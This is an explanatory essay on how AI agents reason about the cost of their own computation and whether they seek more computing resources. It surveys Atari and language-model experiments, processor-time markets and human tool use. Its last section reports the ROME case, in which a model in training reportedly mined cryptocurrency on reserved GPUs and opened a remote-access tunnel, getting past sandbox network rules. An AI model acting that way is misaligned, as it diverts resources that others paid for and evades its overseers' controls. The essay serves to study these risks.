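The other test would keep the menu closed but make the agent much more capable, with a better planner and a detailed model of its surroundings. If it still obtained no extra computing power, the closed menu would be enough to explain that result in capable agents too. If it found an indirect route, as the sorter could on the shared computer, the menu had worked for the earlier agents partly because they were too limited to find one. Neither test appears in the work of Horvitz, Russell and Subramanian, or Callaway and colleagues that this comparison draws on.

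The closed menu and the fixed machine are enough to explain why the published agents did not seek resources, and limited ability would probably have been enough too. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of what a capable agent with an open menu would do.

### Safeguards or simplifications?

The designers give mathematical or practical reasons for these features, which suggests they did not mean them as safeguards. Bounded optimality is a property of a program on a given machine, so the machine has to stay fixed for the definition to make sense. If the program could replace the machine, one would have to compare whole histories of programs and machines. The value of computation is also much easier to calculate when computations affect only beliefs and cost.

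Horvitz and Breese took the total supply of resources as given for a similar practical reason, since they were studying how to divide it.

The aim of Russell's RALPH project (Rational Agents with Limited Performance Hardware) fits this reading. According to a grant abstract reproduced by Grantome, a database of research awards, the project was meant to find out how limited computational resources affect the design of optimal decision-making systems. An agent that could extend its hardware at will would not have had the limit that the project was set up to study. The same grant supported Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality.

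Horvitz worried about harm from poor or late decisions. His dissertation warns that patients may suffer if designers avoid principled methods in systems that advise physicians or control medical devices autonomously. He proposed giving such systems more decision theory, including a better account of their own computation.

A designer who relied on these features as safeguards would need to look for indirect routes to more computing, such as a feeder that the agent can slow down or an operating system that favours long calculations. Russell and Subramanian's simulations measured utility, throughput and accuracy, so they were not designed to find such routes, which the definitions in their model ruled out.

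## What do learning agents do when they are charged for their own computation?

Protos and the mail sorter followed rules that researchers had derived, so a reader could work out on paper when they would stop computing. Since 2024, several groups have instead penalized or limited a neural network's computation and let the network learn when to think.

### An Atari player that pays for each decision

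In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The games run at 60 frames a second. The baseline agent, a deep Q-network, processes every fifth frame, so it makes 12 decisions a second whatever is happening on the screen. For each decision, it interprets the picture, chooses an action, stores the experience and learns from it. Because these steps are all the computing the agent does, the number of decisions measures its computing in a way that does not depend on the hardware.

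The new agent, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, which can be 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It does almost no computing while it repeats an action, so it can make 12, 6, 3 or 1.5 decisions a second. Its reward at each step t is

r(t) = r_task(t) − c(t),

where r_task(t) is the reward from the game. The charge c(t) equals a constant c if the agent has just made a decision, and 0 while it is repeating an action.

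Orenstein and colleagues explain the formula using the example of a computer that steers a solar panel. The computer uses some of the electricity the panel produces, so its reward should be the electricity left to export. Atari points and computing have no common unit, so for each game Orenstein and colleagues set c to the total reward of a fully trained baseline agent divided by the number of decisions the agent made to earn it.

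This charge reduces the baseline's net score to zero. If the baseline earns 20 points with 400 decisions, c is 0.05 and the total charge is 400 × 0.05 = 20 points. An agent that earned 18 points with 120 decisions would be charged 6 points and keep 12.

Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, with ten runs for each game. Compute DQN scored higher than the baseline on 75 per cent of 46 games, and it made 3.6 decisions a second on average instead of 12. Its largest gain was 487 per cent, on Amidar. Its worst result was on Demon Attack, where it scored 30 per cent below the baseline. The comparison leaves out three games on which the baseline reached less than a tenth of the human score.

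Both agents made the same number of decisions, but the baseline played 200 million frames in each game while Compute DQN played between 262 million and 1.34 billion, because more of the game goes by when the agent repeats an action for longer. The extra play could have helped Compute DQN, although across games Orenstein and colleagues found no link between a lower decision rate and a larger gain. They also trained a baseline that always made 4 decisions a second. Compute DQN beat this slower baseline on only 61 per cent of 44 games, so part of its advantage came from deciding less often.

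The rest presumably came from choosing when to decide. In Pong, the trained agent tended to decide more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often after hitting it. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and less often while the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks. Its decision rate in Breakout halved during the first million decisions of training and then rose again. An agent that cannot yet play gains little from a decision but is still penalized for it, so it does best to decide rarely.

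Orenstein and colleagues also trained agents at a tenth, a fifth, five times and ten times the original charge. The agents made more decisions as the charge fell, approaching 12 a second. They still played Pong well at very low decision rates, but high charges lowered their scores in Breakout and Asterix.

The agent can lower its decision rate but cannot raise it above the baseline's. This limit probably mattered little at the original charge, since the agent mostly stayed well below 12. At the lowest charge, a higher limit might have helped. A faster processor would not have helped, because the game waits while the agent computes and the agent, like the mail sorter, is charged only for the work it does, not for time.

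### The value of computation as a training reward

A language model can work through a problem in writing before it answers. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, often improves the answer, but the model has to compute every token, meaning every word or piece of a word. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward for such chains:

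R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z).

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer, z is the chain of thought, and π is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises that probability. Protos had to predict such a gain, whereas this reward measures it afterwards, using an answer the researchers already know. The model does not calculate the reward when it answers a new question.

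In each of five rounds of training, the model wrote four chains for every question. The researchers kept the chains whose reward was above the average for that question and trained the model to imitate them. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without any reasoning. A 60-token chain raises this to 0.8, and a 100-token chain raises it to 0.9. The natural log of the probability rises by 1.39 for the first chain and 1.50 for the second. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 per token gives rewards of −4.61 and −8.50. The shorter chain is above the average, so the model learns from it.

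Both rewards in this example are negative, so a model that applied the formula literally would not reason at all. The gain from a 100-token chain would offset its penalty only if the chain made the correct answer about 22,000 times as probable. The method avoids this outcome by comparing chains with one another and not with an immediate answer. A useless 10-token chain would still have the best reward of the three, at −1, so it matters that the researchers can also discard chains that lead to a wrong answer. They chose the penalty of 0.1 per token to put penalties and gains on a similar scale, so it does not represent money or energy.

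They trained two of Meta's Llama models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The table compares the results with those of two alternatives. One is to show a model a few worked examples without further training. The other is STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, whatever their length.

| Model | Method | Accuracy score (%) | Tokens per answer |
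|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Worked examples | 34.8 | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| | Value of computation | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Worked examples | 56.4 | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| | Value of computation | 63.5 | 146 |

The new method used 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens than STaR. Its lead in accuracy was within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that it saved computation without losing accuracy.

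A shorter average could mean that the model had learned to think less about everything, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The smaller model used 72 tokens on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones, or 50 per cent fewer on the easy ones, compared with 34 per cent fewer after STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36 per cent with either method. The larger model had learned to write less, but it was no better at matching its effort to the question than it was after STaR. It also scored lower on a test outside its training subjects, with 36.4 against 40.2 after STaR.

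Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, observe that this training optimises the model's existing reasoning without adding a component to monitor it. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, added one by training a second, smaller model to monitor the chain of thought of an unchanged reasoning model. After each paragraph, this controller selects an instruction for the reasoner to continue, be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or stop and answer. These options form a computation menu like Protos's, with two additional ways to continue.

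The controller earns −1 for a wrong answer, however short. For a correct answer it earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for brevity relative to the other correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The controller therefore never gains by cutting a chain short if that makes the answer wrong.

On four mathematics and science tests, the controller raised the reasoner's average accuracy from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent and reduced the number of tokens it generated by 47 per cent. Without further training, the same controller raised the accuracy of a different reasoner, Qwen3-14B, from 71.0 to 74.1 per cent and cut its tokens by 54 per cent.

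After training to save tokens, this controller intervened less often. On the hardest problems in one mathematics test, it chose "continue" 0.6 per cent of the time before training and 77 per cent afterwards. Several much larger models did worse as controllers without this training. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, cut the tokens on that test by 54 per cent, but accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 per cent. The results also depended on the size of the bonus. When Wen and colleagues doubled it to 1, accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems was 30.7 per cent, compared with 56.7 at the original setting and 50.0 with no controller.

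The reward counts only the reasoner's tokens and leaves out the controller's own computation, whereas Horvitz and Breese's equations included both. However, Wen and colleagues report that the whole system answers faster with the controller than without it.

### Sharing one budget between questions

In these experiments, the penalty for each unit of computation stayed the same however much the agent computed. When several questions share a fixed budget, an agent that uses tokens on one question gives up the reward it could have earned by using them on another. Dean and Boddy's robot faced the same tradeoff when it divided its time between a bolt and a gear.

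In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models take the cost of their own computation into account. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question shown and one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them.

The models mostly worked through each exam from top to bottom. The order in which they took the questions correlated with the order on the page at 0.68 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Later questions received fewer tokens, and this tendency was stronger on longer exams. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens it received, with a correlation of at most 0.11.

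To find which questions were worth the tokens, Fan and colleagues gave each model every question separately, with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token, giving a value of zero to any the model failed. In ten-question exams, the models' choices matched the best questions no more often than expected by chance. About 32 per cent of their reasoning tokens went to questions they had failed with the larger budget. This figure may overstate the waste, because a model that failed a question once might solve it on another attempt.

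When asked to plan their use of the budget, the open-weight models spread it over more questions but took no more account of how many points each question was worth. The models were also tested with the budget split equally, answering each question separately with its own share. Compared with this equal split, the shared budget was better by 2.6 percentage points on average with 5 questions, but with 20 it was worse for all seven models, by 5 percentage points on average. The equal split would therefore have served them better on the long exams, even though it ignores both value and difficulty. However, answering questions separately also removes any distraction from the other questions.

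In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn some of this skill. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on sets of three mathematics problems, with a budget of 1,024 tokens per set. The model sees all three problems but must answer them in order. Before each one, it writes down either a predicted solution length (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or a decision to skip the problem. Generation stops when the budget runs out.

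First, the model learned to make these predictions from its own attempts. Its training data paired each solved problem with the number of tokens the solution had taken, and marked a problem "skip" if every attempt had failed. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model earned a point for a problem only if its answer was correct and the solution's length fell in the predicted range. The predictions matched actual use in 87 to 92 per cent of cases. This figure doesn't measure foresight alone, because a model could also earn the point by fitting its solution to the length it had predicted.

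The papers were hardest when the difficult problems came first. With 512 tokens, half the training budget, the model scored 0.93 out of 3 on these papers, up from 0.15 before training. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 0.49. With 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 1.12 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 1.27.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version in two stages that made no predictions. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it did slightly better than the full method (1.19 against 1.12), but with 512 tokens it did much worse (0.68 against 0.93). For this model, explicitly estimating its own costs helped when the budget was tighter than in training.

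The scores also give a rough estimate of the marginal value of compute. On the papers with difficult problems first, raising the budget from 512 to 1,024 tokens added 0.19 points. Doubling it to 2,048 added about 0.01, and doubling it again to 4,096 added almost nothing. A larger budget would have helped this model little, even though it solved barely more than one problem in three.

### An agent that spends more of its allowance

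Most of these systems use less computing when they learn to take its cost into account, but the agent that Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe in *Thinking Before Thinking* uses more. It tackles long tasks, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. A controller directs "workers", which are separate runs of a language model that do the work. In each cycle, the controller assesses progress, proposes next steps, judges which of them is worth its cost given the remaining budget, and assigns the work. Its own model calls count against the same budget as the workers'.

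One experiment compared an agent that has an elaborate controller with a simpler agent that has the same workers but chooses each step in a single call. Each agent had up to 1,200 model calls per programming task and access to the number remaining. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the simpler agent used about 18 per cent of its allowance and passed 63.7 per cent of the tests, while the agent with the elaborate controller passed 71.5 per cent. Across three models, the agent with the elaborate controller used between 89 and 101 per cent of its allowance. It could exceed 100 per cent because the system checks the budget only between cycles and lets workers that are already running finish.

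Using more calls was reasonable here, since unused calls brought no reward and calls within the allowance carried no penalty. As the allowance grew from 400 calls to 1,200, the agent's score with GPT-5.5 rose from 64.1 to 71.5 per cent, while the simpler agent stayed near 64 because it did not find a way to use the larger allowance. Making more calls was not enough on its own either. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent.

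With Opus 4.8, the elaborate controller's extra deliberation helped only at larger budgets. At 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6 per cent, 6 points less than the simpler agent. Unlike Horvitz and Breese, Dahal and colleagues have no formula for how much to plan. Their controller is a language model that follows written instructions to judge whether a step is worthwhile, and it was not trained to estimate that value.

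### Given prices, learned responses

Like the classical agents, these systems receive their price or allowance from someone else.

| System | Price of computing | Limit | Source of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute DQN | c per decision | 12 decisions a second | Trial and error in each game |
| De Sabbata and colleagues' models | 0.1 per token, in training | No shared budget | Imitation of the model's own best chains |
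| MetaCtrl | Smaller bonus for longer correct answers, in training | No preset budget | Reinforcement learning |
| Models tested by Fan and colleagues | None | One token budget per exam | General training, not for this task |
| ROI-Reasoning | None | 1,024 tokens in training | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Dahal and colleagues' agent | None | 100 or 1,200 model calls | Written instructions to a language model |

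A designer can read Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping table before the program runs. Nobody programmed Compute DQN to decide more often when the ball approaches its paddle, and Orenstein and colleagues discovered that it does by recording trained agents and watching their behaviour. A designer can still study such an agent's objective and observe what it does, but it is much harder to find out whether the network contains anything like a plan.

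Like a compiled rule, a learned policy can become outdated. Compute DQN does not receive the price as an input, so the researchers had to train new agents for each price they tested. If the price fell, an agent trained at the old price would behave the same way unless it continued to learn. ROI-Reasoning and the agent from Meta receive their budget as an input and can adjust to a different one, within limits.

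None of these studies gave the agent a way to increase its computing allowance. Compute DQN had no action that raised its maximum decision rate, ROI-Reasoning's model had to stop when it ran out of tokens, and every worker that Dahal and colleagues' controller launched used up calls from the same total. The studies therefore could not show whether a learned policy would seek more computing if it could.

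The Atari agent's training budget limited the number of decisions, not frames. By repeating actions for longer, the agent saw up to 6.7 times as much of a game as the baseline during training. It was not rewarded for this extra experience, so it had no incentive to repeat actions to get it.

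## What happens when an agent can obtain more computing resources?

Most research on metareasoning assumed that the agent's machine was fixed. In the late 1980s, other researchers were designing computer systems in which programs could pay for more processor time. They wanted to divide machines sensibly among programs belonging to different people.

### Markets for processor time

Many operating systems give each running process an equal turn on the processor. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler point out that whenever one program starts more processes, the others get less time. If four programs run one process each, each gets a quarter of the processor's time. If one of them starts four more, it has five of the eight processes and gets 62.5 per cent of the time. A program can gain this extra time without any information about the hardware.

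Miller and Drexler proposed that every processor and block of memory should have an owner who charges programs for using it. A program would pass its costs on to the program or person it serves, and could add a fee. If the person who finally pays also owned the machine, the money would circulate inside it, but the prices would still help programs make choices. For example, a program that has worked out an answer can either store it or recalculate it each time it is needed. If recalculating costs 2 cents and other programs ask for the answer three times an hour, storing it is worthwhile as long as the memory rents for less than 6 cents an hour.

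A program normally has to be running to make a bid, so if the price of processor time stays above its bid, it never runs and can never raise the bid. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller solve this with bids that rise automatically at a fixed rate. A program enters a bid of zero and sleeps until its bid is the highest. It then pays the second-highest bid and runs for one slice of time. If the price of a slice is steady at 20 and the program's bid rises by 1 per slice, the program runs in about one slice out of 20. If the price doubles, it runs in one out of 40, so it spends an average of 1 per slice whatever the price.

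When one program requests a service from another, it pays for the work by giving the second program access to its expense account. The first program can limit its spending by opening a new account with a fixed sum, but the work may stop half-finished if the money runs out.

Drexler and Miller meant these bidding rules as a starting point for better ones. The rules do not compare the price of processor time with the value of the computation, so only the money in its account limits what a program spends. Even that limit could be loose, because programs can earn money. Drexler and Miller expected owners to add processors whenever the price of processor time rose well above the cost of new hardware. A program in such a market cannot alter the processor it runs on, but heavy bidding would lead people to install more machines.

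Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems as ways to evolve software more competent than anything people can design directly. If programs that earn more than they cost survive and spread, selection could favour programs that are good at obtaining resources, even if none of them contains a plan to do so. But nobody had observed such a market when the paper was published.

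### Spawn

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a working market in which programs competed for the idle time of networked workstations. They also describe the Worms project, an earlier experiment on Xerox computers that had no prices. A "worm" was a program in several segments, each on a different machine, and every segment kept searching the network for idle machines to copy itself to. The worm sought computing power because its designers had programmed it to. The project was impractical, partly because the controls on the worm were rudimentary and the machines had no protection.

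In Spawn, each idle workstation auctioned its next slice of time, which lasted 60 seconds in most of the tests on real machines. The highest bidder had the machine to itself for that slice but paid only the second-highest bid, or nothing if there was no other bidder. This rule gives a program a reason to bid what the slice is worth to it. Suppose a slice is worth 5 to a program and the only rival bids 3. The program pays 3 whether it bids 4 or 5, but if it bids 2, it loses a slice worth more than its price.

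A large computation in Spawn was a tree of programs. Money entered at the top of the tree at a steady rate, and each manager program divided what it received among the programs it had started. Managers could not create money, so starting more programs did not give a computation a larger budget. System administrators negotiated each user's income, and the design let users earn more by selling idle time on their own workstations. A program could extend its time by paying the current price, but if it used more time than it had bought, a separate process on the machine terminated it.

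Waldspurger and colleagues tested the market with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an average from many independent random trials and so can use almost any number of processors. A single simulation on an otherwise idle network quickly spread to every available machine, up to nine. It ran about 90 per cent as many trials per second as separate programs could have run on the same machines without the market.

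When several simulations competed, each got a share of computing time close to its share of the money. These are the results of two simulated networks with three competing programs each:

| Network | Shares of the money | Shares of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 machines | 62.5, 31.3 and 6.3 per cent | 68, 26 and 6 per cent |
| 64 machines | 50, 33 and 17 per cent | 52, 31 and 17 per cent |

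Prices also matched the theory's predictions. On six real machines, money entered the market at 6 cents a second, so the price should have settled at 1 cent per machine per second. The measured average was 0.98 cents. In another test, a new program doubled the amount of money entering the market, and the price doubled within a few auctions.

These programs sought computing power and took more of it when it was cheap, but they only partly followed the purchase rule because none of them estimated what another slice would add to its answer. In the fairness tests on real machines, each subtask bid all its money on the next available slice, so its bids depended on a budget set by people rather than on an estimate.

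We can calculate the difference for a Monte Carlo simulation, whose error falls in proportion to 1/√n after n trials. Suppose the program's total loss is 1/√n plus whatever it pays for the trials. The table compares a program that buys trials only while they are worth their price with one that always spends 0.05.

| Price per trial | Trials worth buying | Their total cost | Trials bought with a budget of 0.05 |
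|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 25 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.0005 | 100 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.0000625 | 400 | 0.025 | 800 |

The budget buys the right number of trials at only one price. When trials are cheap, the program with the budget buys twice as many as it should, and when they are expensive, it buys about half as many. Waldspurger and colleagues suggest improving this by giving a simulation most of its money at the start for a rough estimate and then paying less for further accuracy.

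A fixed budget limits even a program whose estimates are wrong or that makes no estimates. But the limit holds only if the program cannot create its own money. Waldspurger and colleagues acknowledge that Spawn was not secure and that they did not try to protect it from users who forged currency or cheated other programs. Nobody tried either in their experiments, so the results show how the market divides time among programs that follow its rules.

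### Sending work to another computer

A program can also move to where computing is available. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposes a market for mobile agents, programs that travel across a network and run on other people's machines. An agent could move from a busy computer to an idle one, or schedule its work for later on a remote host. It would pay its hosts from a limited endowment of a scarce currency, which would also limit the damage it could do if it tried to overwhelm a machine. Hosts would pass their revenue to their users, who could spend it on launching more agents.

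A robot with a network connection faces a similar choice. With 3 seconds to spend on a bolt and a gear worth twice as much, the conveyor-belt robot achieved a total value of 2.369 on its own processor. Suppose it can send one of the two images to a remote computer that is four times as fast while it works on the other object itself. Sending the image and receiving the answer takes part of the 3 seconds. Dean and Boddy's robot did not have this option, so these calculations are new.

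| Time lost to the network | What to send | Total value | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The gear | 2.950 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 seconds | The bolt | 2.765 | 0.40 |
| 2.9 seconds | Nothing | 2.369 | 0 |

If the connection is fast, the robot should send the gear, the more valuable object, because the remote computer can do more analysis than the robot can. If the connection is slower, the robot should analyse the gear itself and send the bolt. If the answer comes back with only a tenth of a second to spare, sending either object makes the result worse, even if the remote computer is free to use.

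The robot pays for each use of remote computing, so it can decide whether to use it for one pair of objects without considering how many more will come. It buys a faster processor only once, so the value of that purchase depends on the number of pairs. Suppose the network takes 1 second, each use of the remote computer costs 0.3, and doubling the speed of the robot's own processor costs 5. Remote computing gains 0.28 per pair after its cost, and the faster processor gains 0.49 per pair before its purchase price. The robot should keep using the remote computer if it expects fewer than 24 pairs, and buy the processor if it expects 24 or more.

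### People and their tools

People cannot replace their brains with faster ones, but they are good at obtaining computation from elsewhere. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that human problems get their structure from three limits: life is short, a brain has a fixed capacity, and people cannot copy the contents of one brain to another.

Griffiths uses rational metareasoning to describe how people cope with the limited computing power of a single brain. They break problems into parts and look for methods they can carry out. Computers have found the shortest solution to every position of a Rubik's cube, never more than 20 moves, and store these solutions in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

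Solving the cube this way involves choosing computations on a fixed machine, much as Protos did. But people also handle problems too large for one brain by dividing the labour, writing things down and founding institutions. Someone with a long column of figures to add can spend ten minutes on it, fetch a calculator or ask a colleague, and the sensible choice depends on the effort each one takes. So a fixed processor limits an agent's computing only if the agent cannot use other processors, as was the case for the mail sorter.

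The horizon matters for people too. Griffiths notes that information is worth more to someone who will have more chances to use it, so people should explore more when they are young and later rely on what they have learned. By the same reasoning, a student has more to gain from spending a month learning to program than someone about to retire does.

In Griffiths' account, machines do not have a fixed computing capacity, because computer scientists can respond to a shortage of time by providing more computation. His example is AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human Go players after simulating many human lifetimes of play. The people who built such systems decided how much computing to provide. Griffiths compares the problems that minds and machines face, so his paper does not test whether a machine would request more computing.

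### ROME and cryptocurrency mining

The best-documented recent case was unplanned. It involved ROME, a language model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out programming tasks by running commands and code. The model practised in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep its actions away from other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team first learned of a problem when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing large amounts of calculation.

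The team at first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, and a comparison with the training records showed that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. According to the team, the agent used processors reserved for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks.

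The team does not report the number of episodes, the share of the processors involved or the amount of money earned. It calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because a side effect, unlike an instrumental action, need not serve a goal. The team offers no evidence that the mining helped the agent earn reward.

Press reports in March 2026 were less cautious about motive:

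- Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* attributes an escape to the agent in its headline.
- ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports that ROME discovered strategies of unauthorised resource acquisition in pursuit of its training objective, and attributes this explanation to the team.
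- Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, writes that the agent had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks.
- Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with the instrumental goals that safety researchers have long warned about.

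The team's description supports none of these accounts of what the agent was trying to achieve. The team quotes no reasoning by the agent and says the actions were unnecessary for the tasks. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* also reports that the researchers ruled out a planted instruction or other manipulation, but the team itself says only that no prompt asked for the mining or the remote connection. The agent could still have read an instruction hidden in a file during a task. The team later used this method to test its agents, but does not mention checking for it here.

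The agent may also have had no motive for mining. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* mentions the possibility that reinforcement learning encouraged the agent to explore. An agent that tries many sequences of commands will sometimes run something useless, and if the episode still succeeds, training may reinforce the useless step along with the rest. The team could test this by comparing how often mining occurred in successful and failed episodes, and by checking whether it became more common during training.

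Cryptocurrency mining is almost the reverse of buying computing power, because it uses processor time to produce money. It would fit the argument for a resource-acquisition drive if the agent had spent the proceeds on its tasks or on more processors, but the team reports no such spending. The team did observe the agent diverting computing power that other people had paid for.

The case does show that budgets offer less protection when an agent can turn processor time into outside money, because the agent then has an income that no sponsor controls. Spawn's programs could spend only what their sponsors gave them, and the mobile agents were to have limited endowments. Axios mentions another agent, which Dan Botero, head of engineering at the AI integration company Anon, built with the OpenClaw software. It reportedly decided without prompting to find a job. Axios gives no details of how it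 reached that decision, and a job would bring the agent money, not computing power.

ROME's designers did not list mining as an option, but they gave it a tool for running code, which let it run any program the machine's permissions allowed. The mail sorter could not buy a processor because its mathematical definition fixed its list of options. An agent with general tools can do whatever the permissions and network controls fail to block. The training system had network rules for each sandbox, and the team does not explain how the traffic got past them.

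The team reports no penalty for computing in the agent's reward. A penalty like the one Orenstein and colleagues used would not necessarily have discouraged the mining, because their formula counts decisions, and an agent can start a mining program with very few. The penalty would have to cover computing on every processor the agent could reach, including those its designers did not know it could use. The team instead wrote tasks that contained hidden security traps and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour in them. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.
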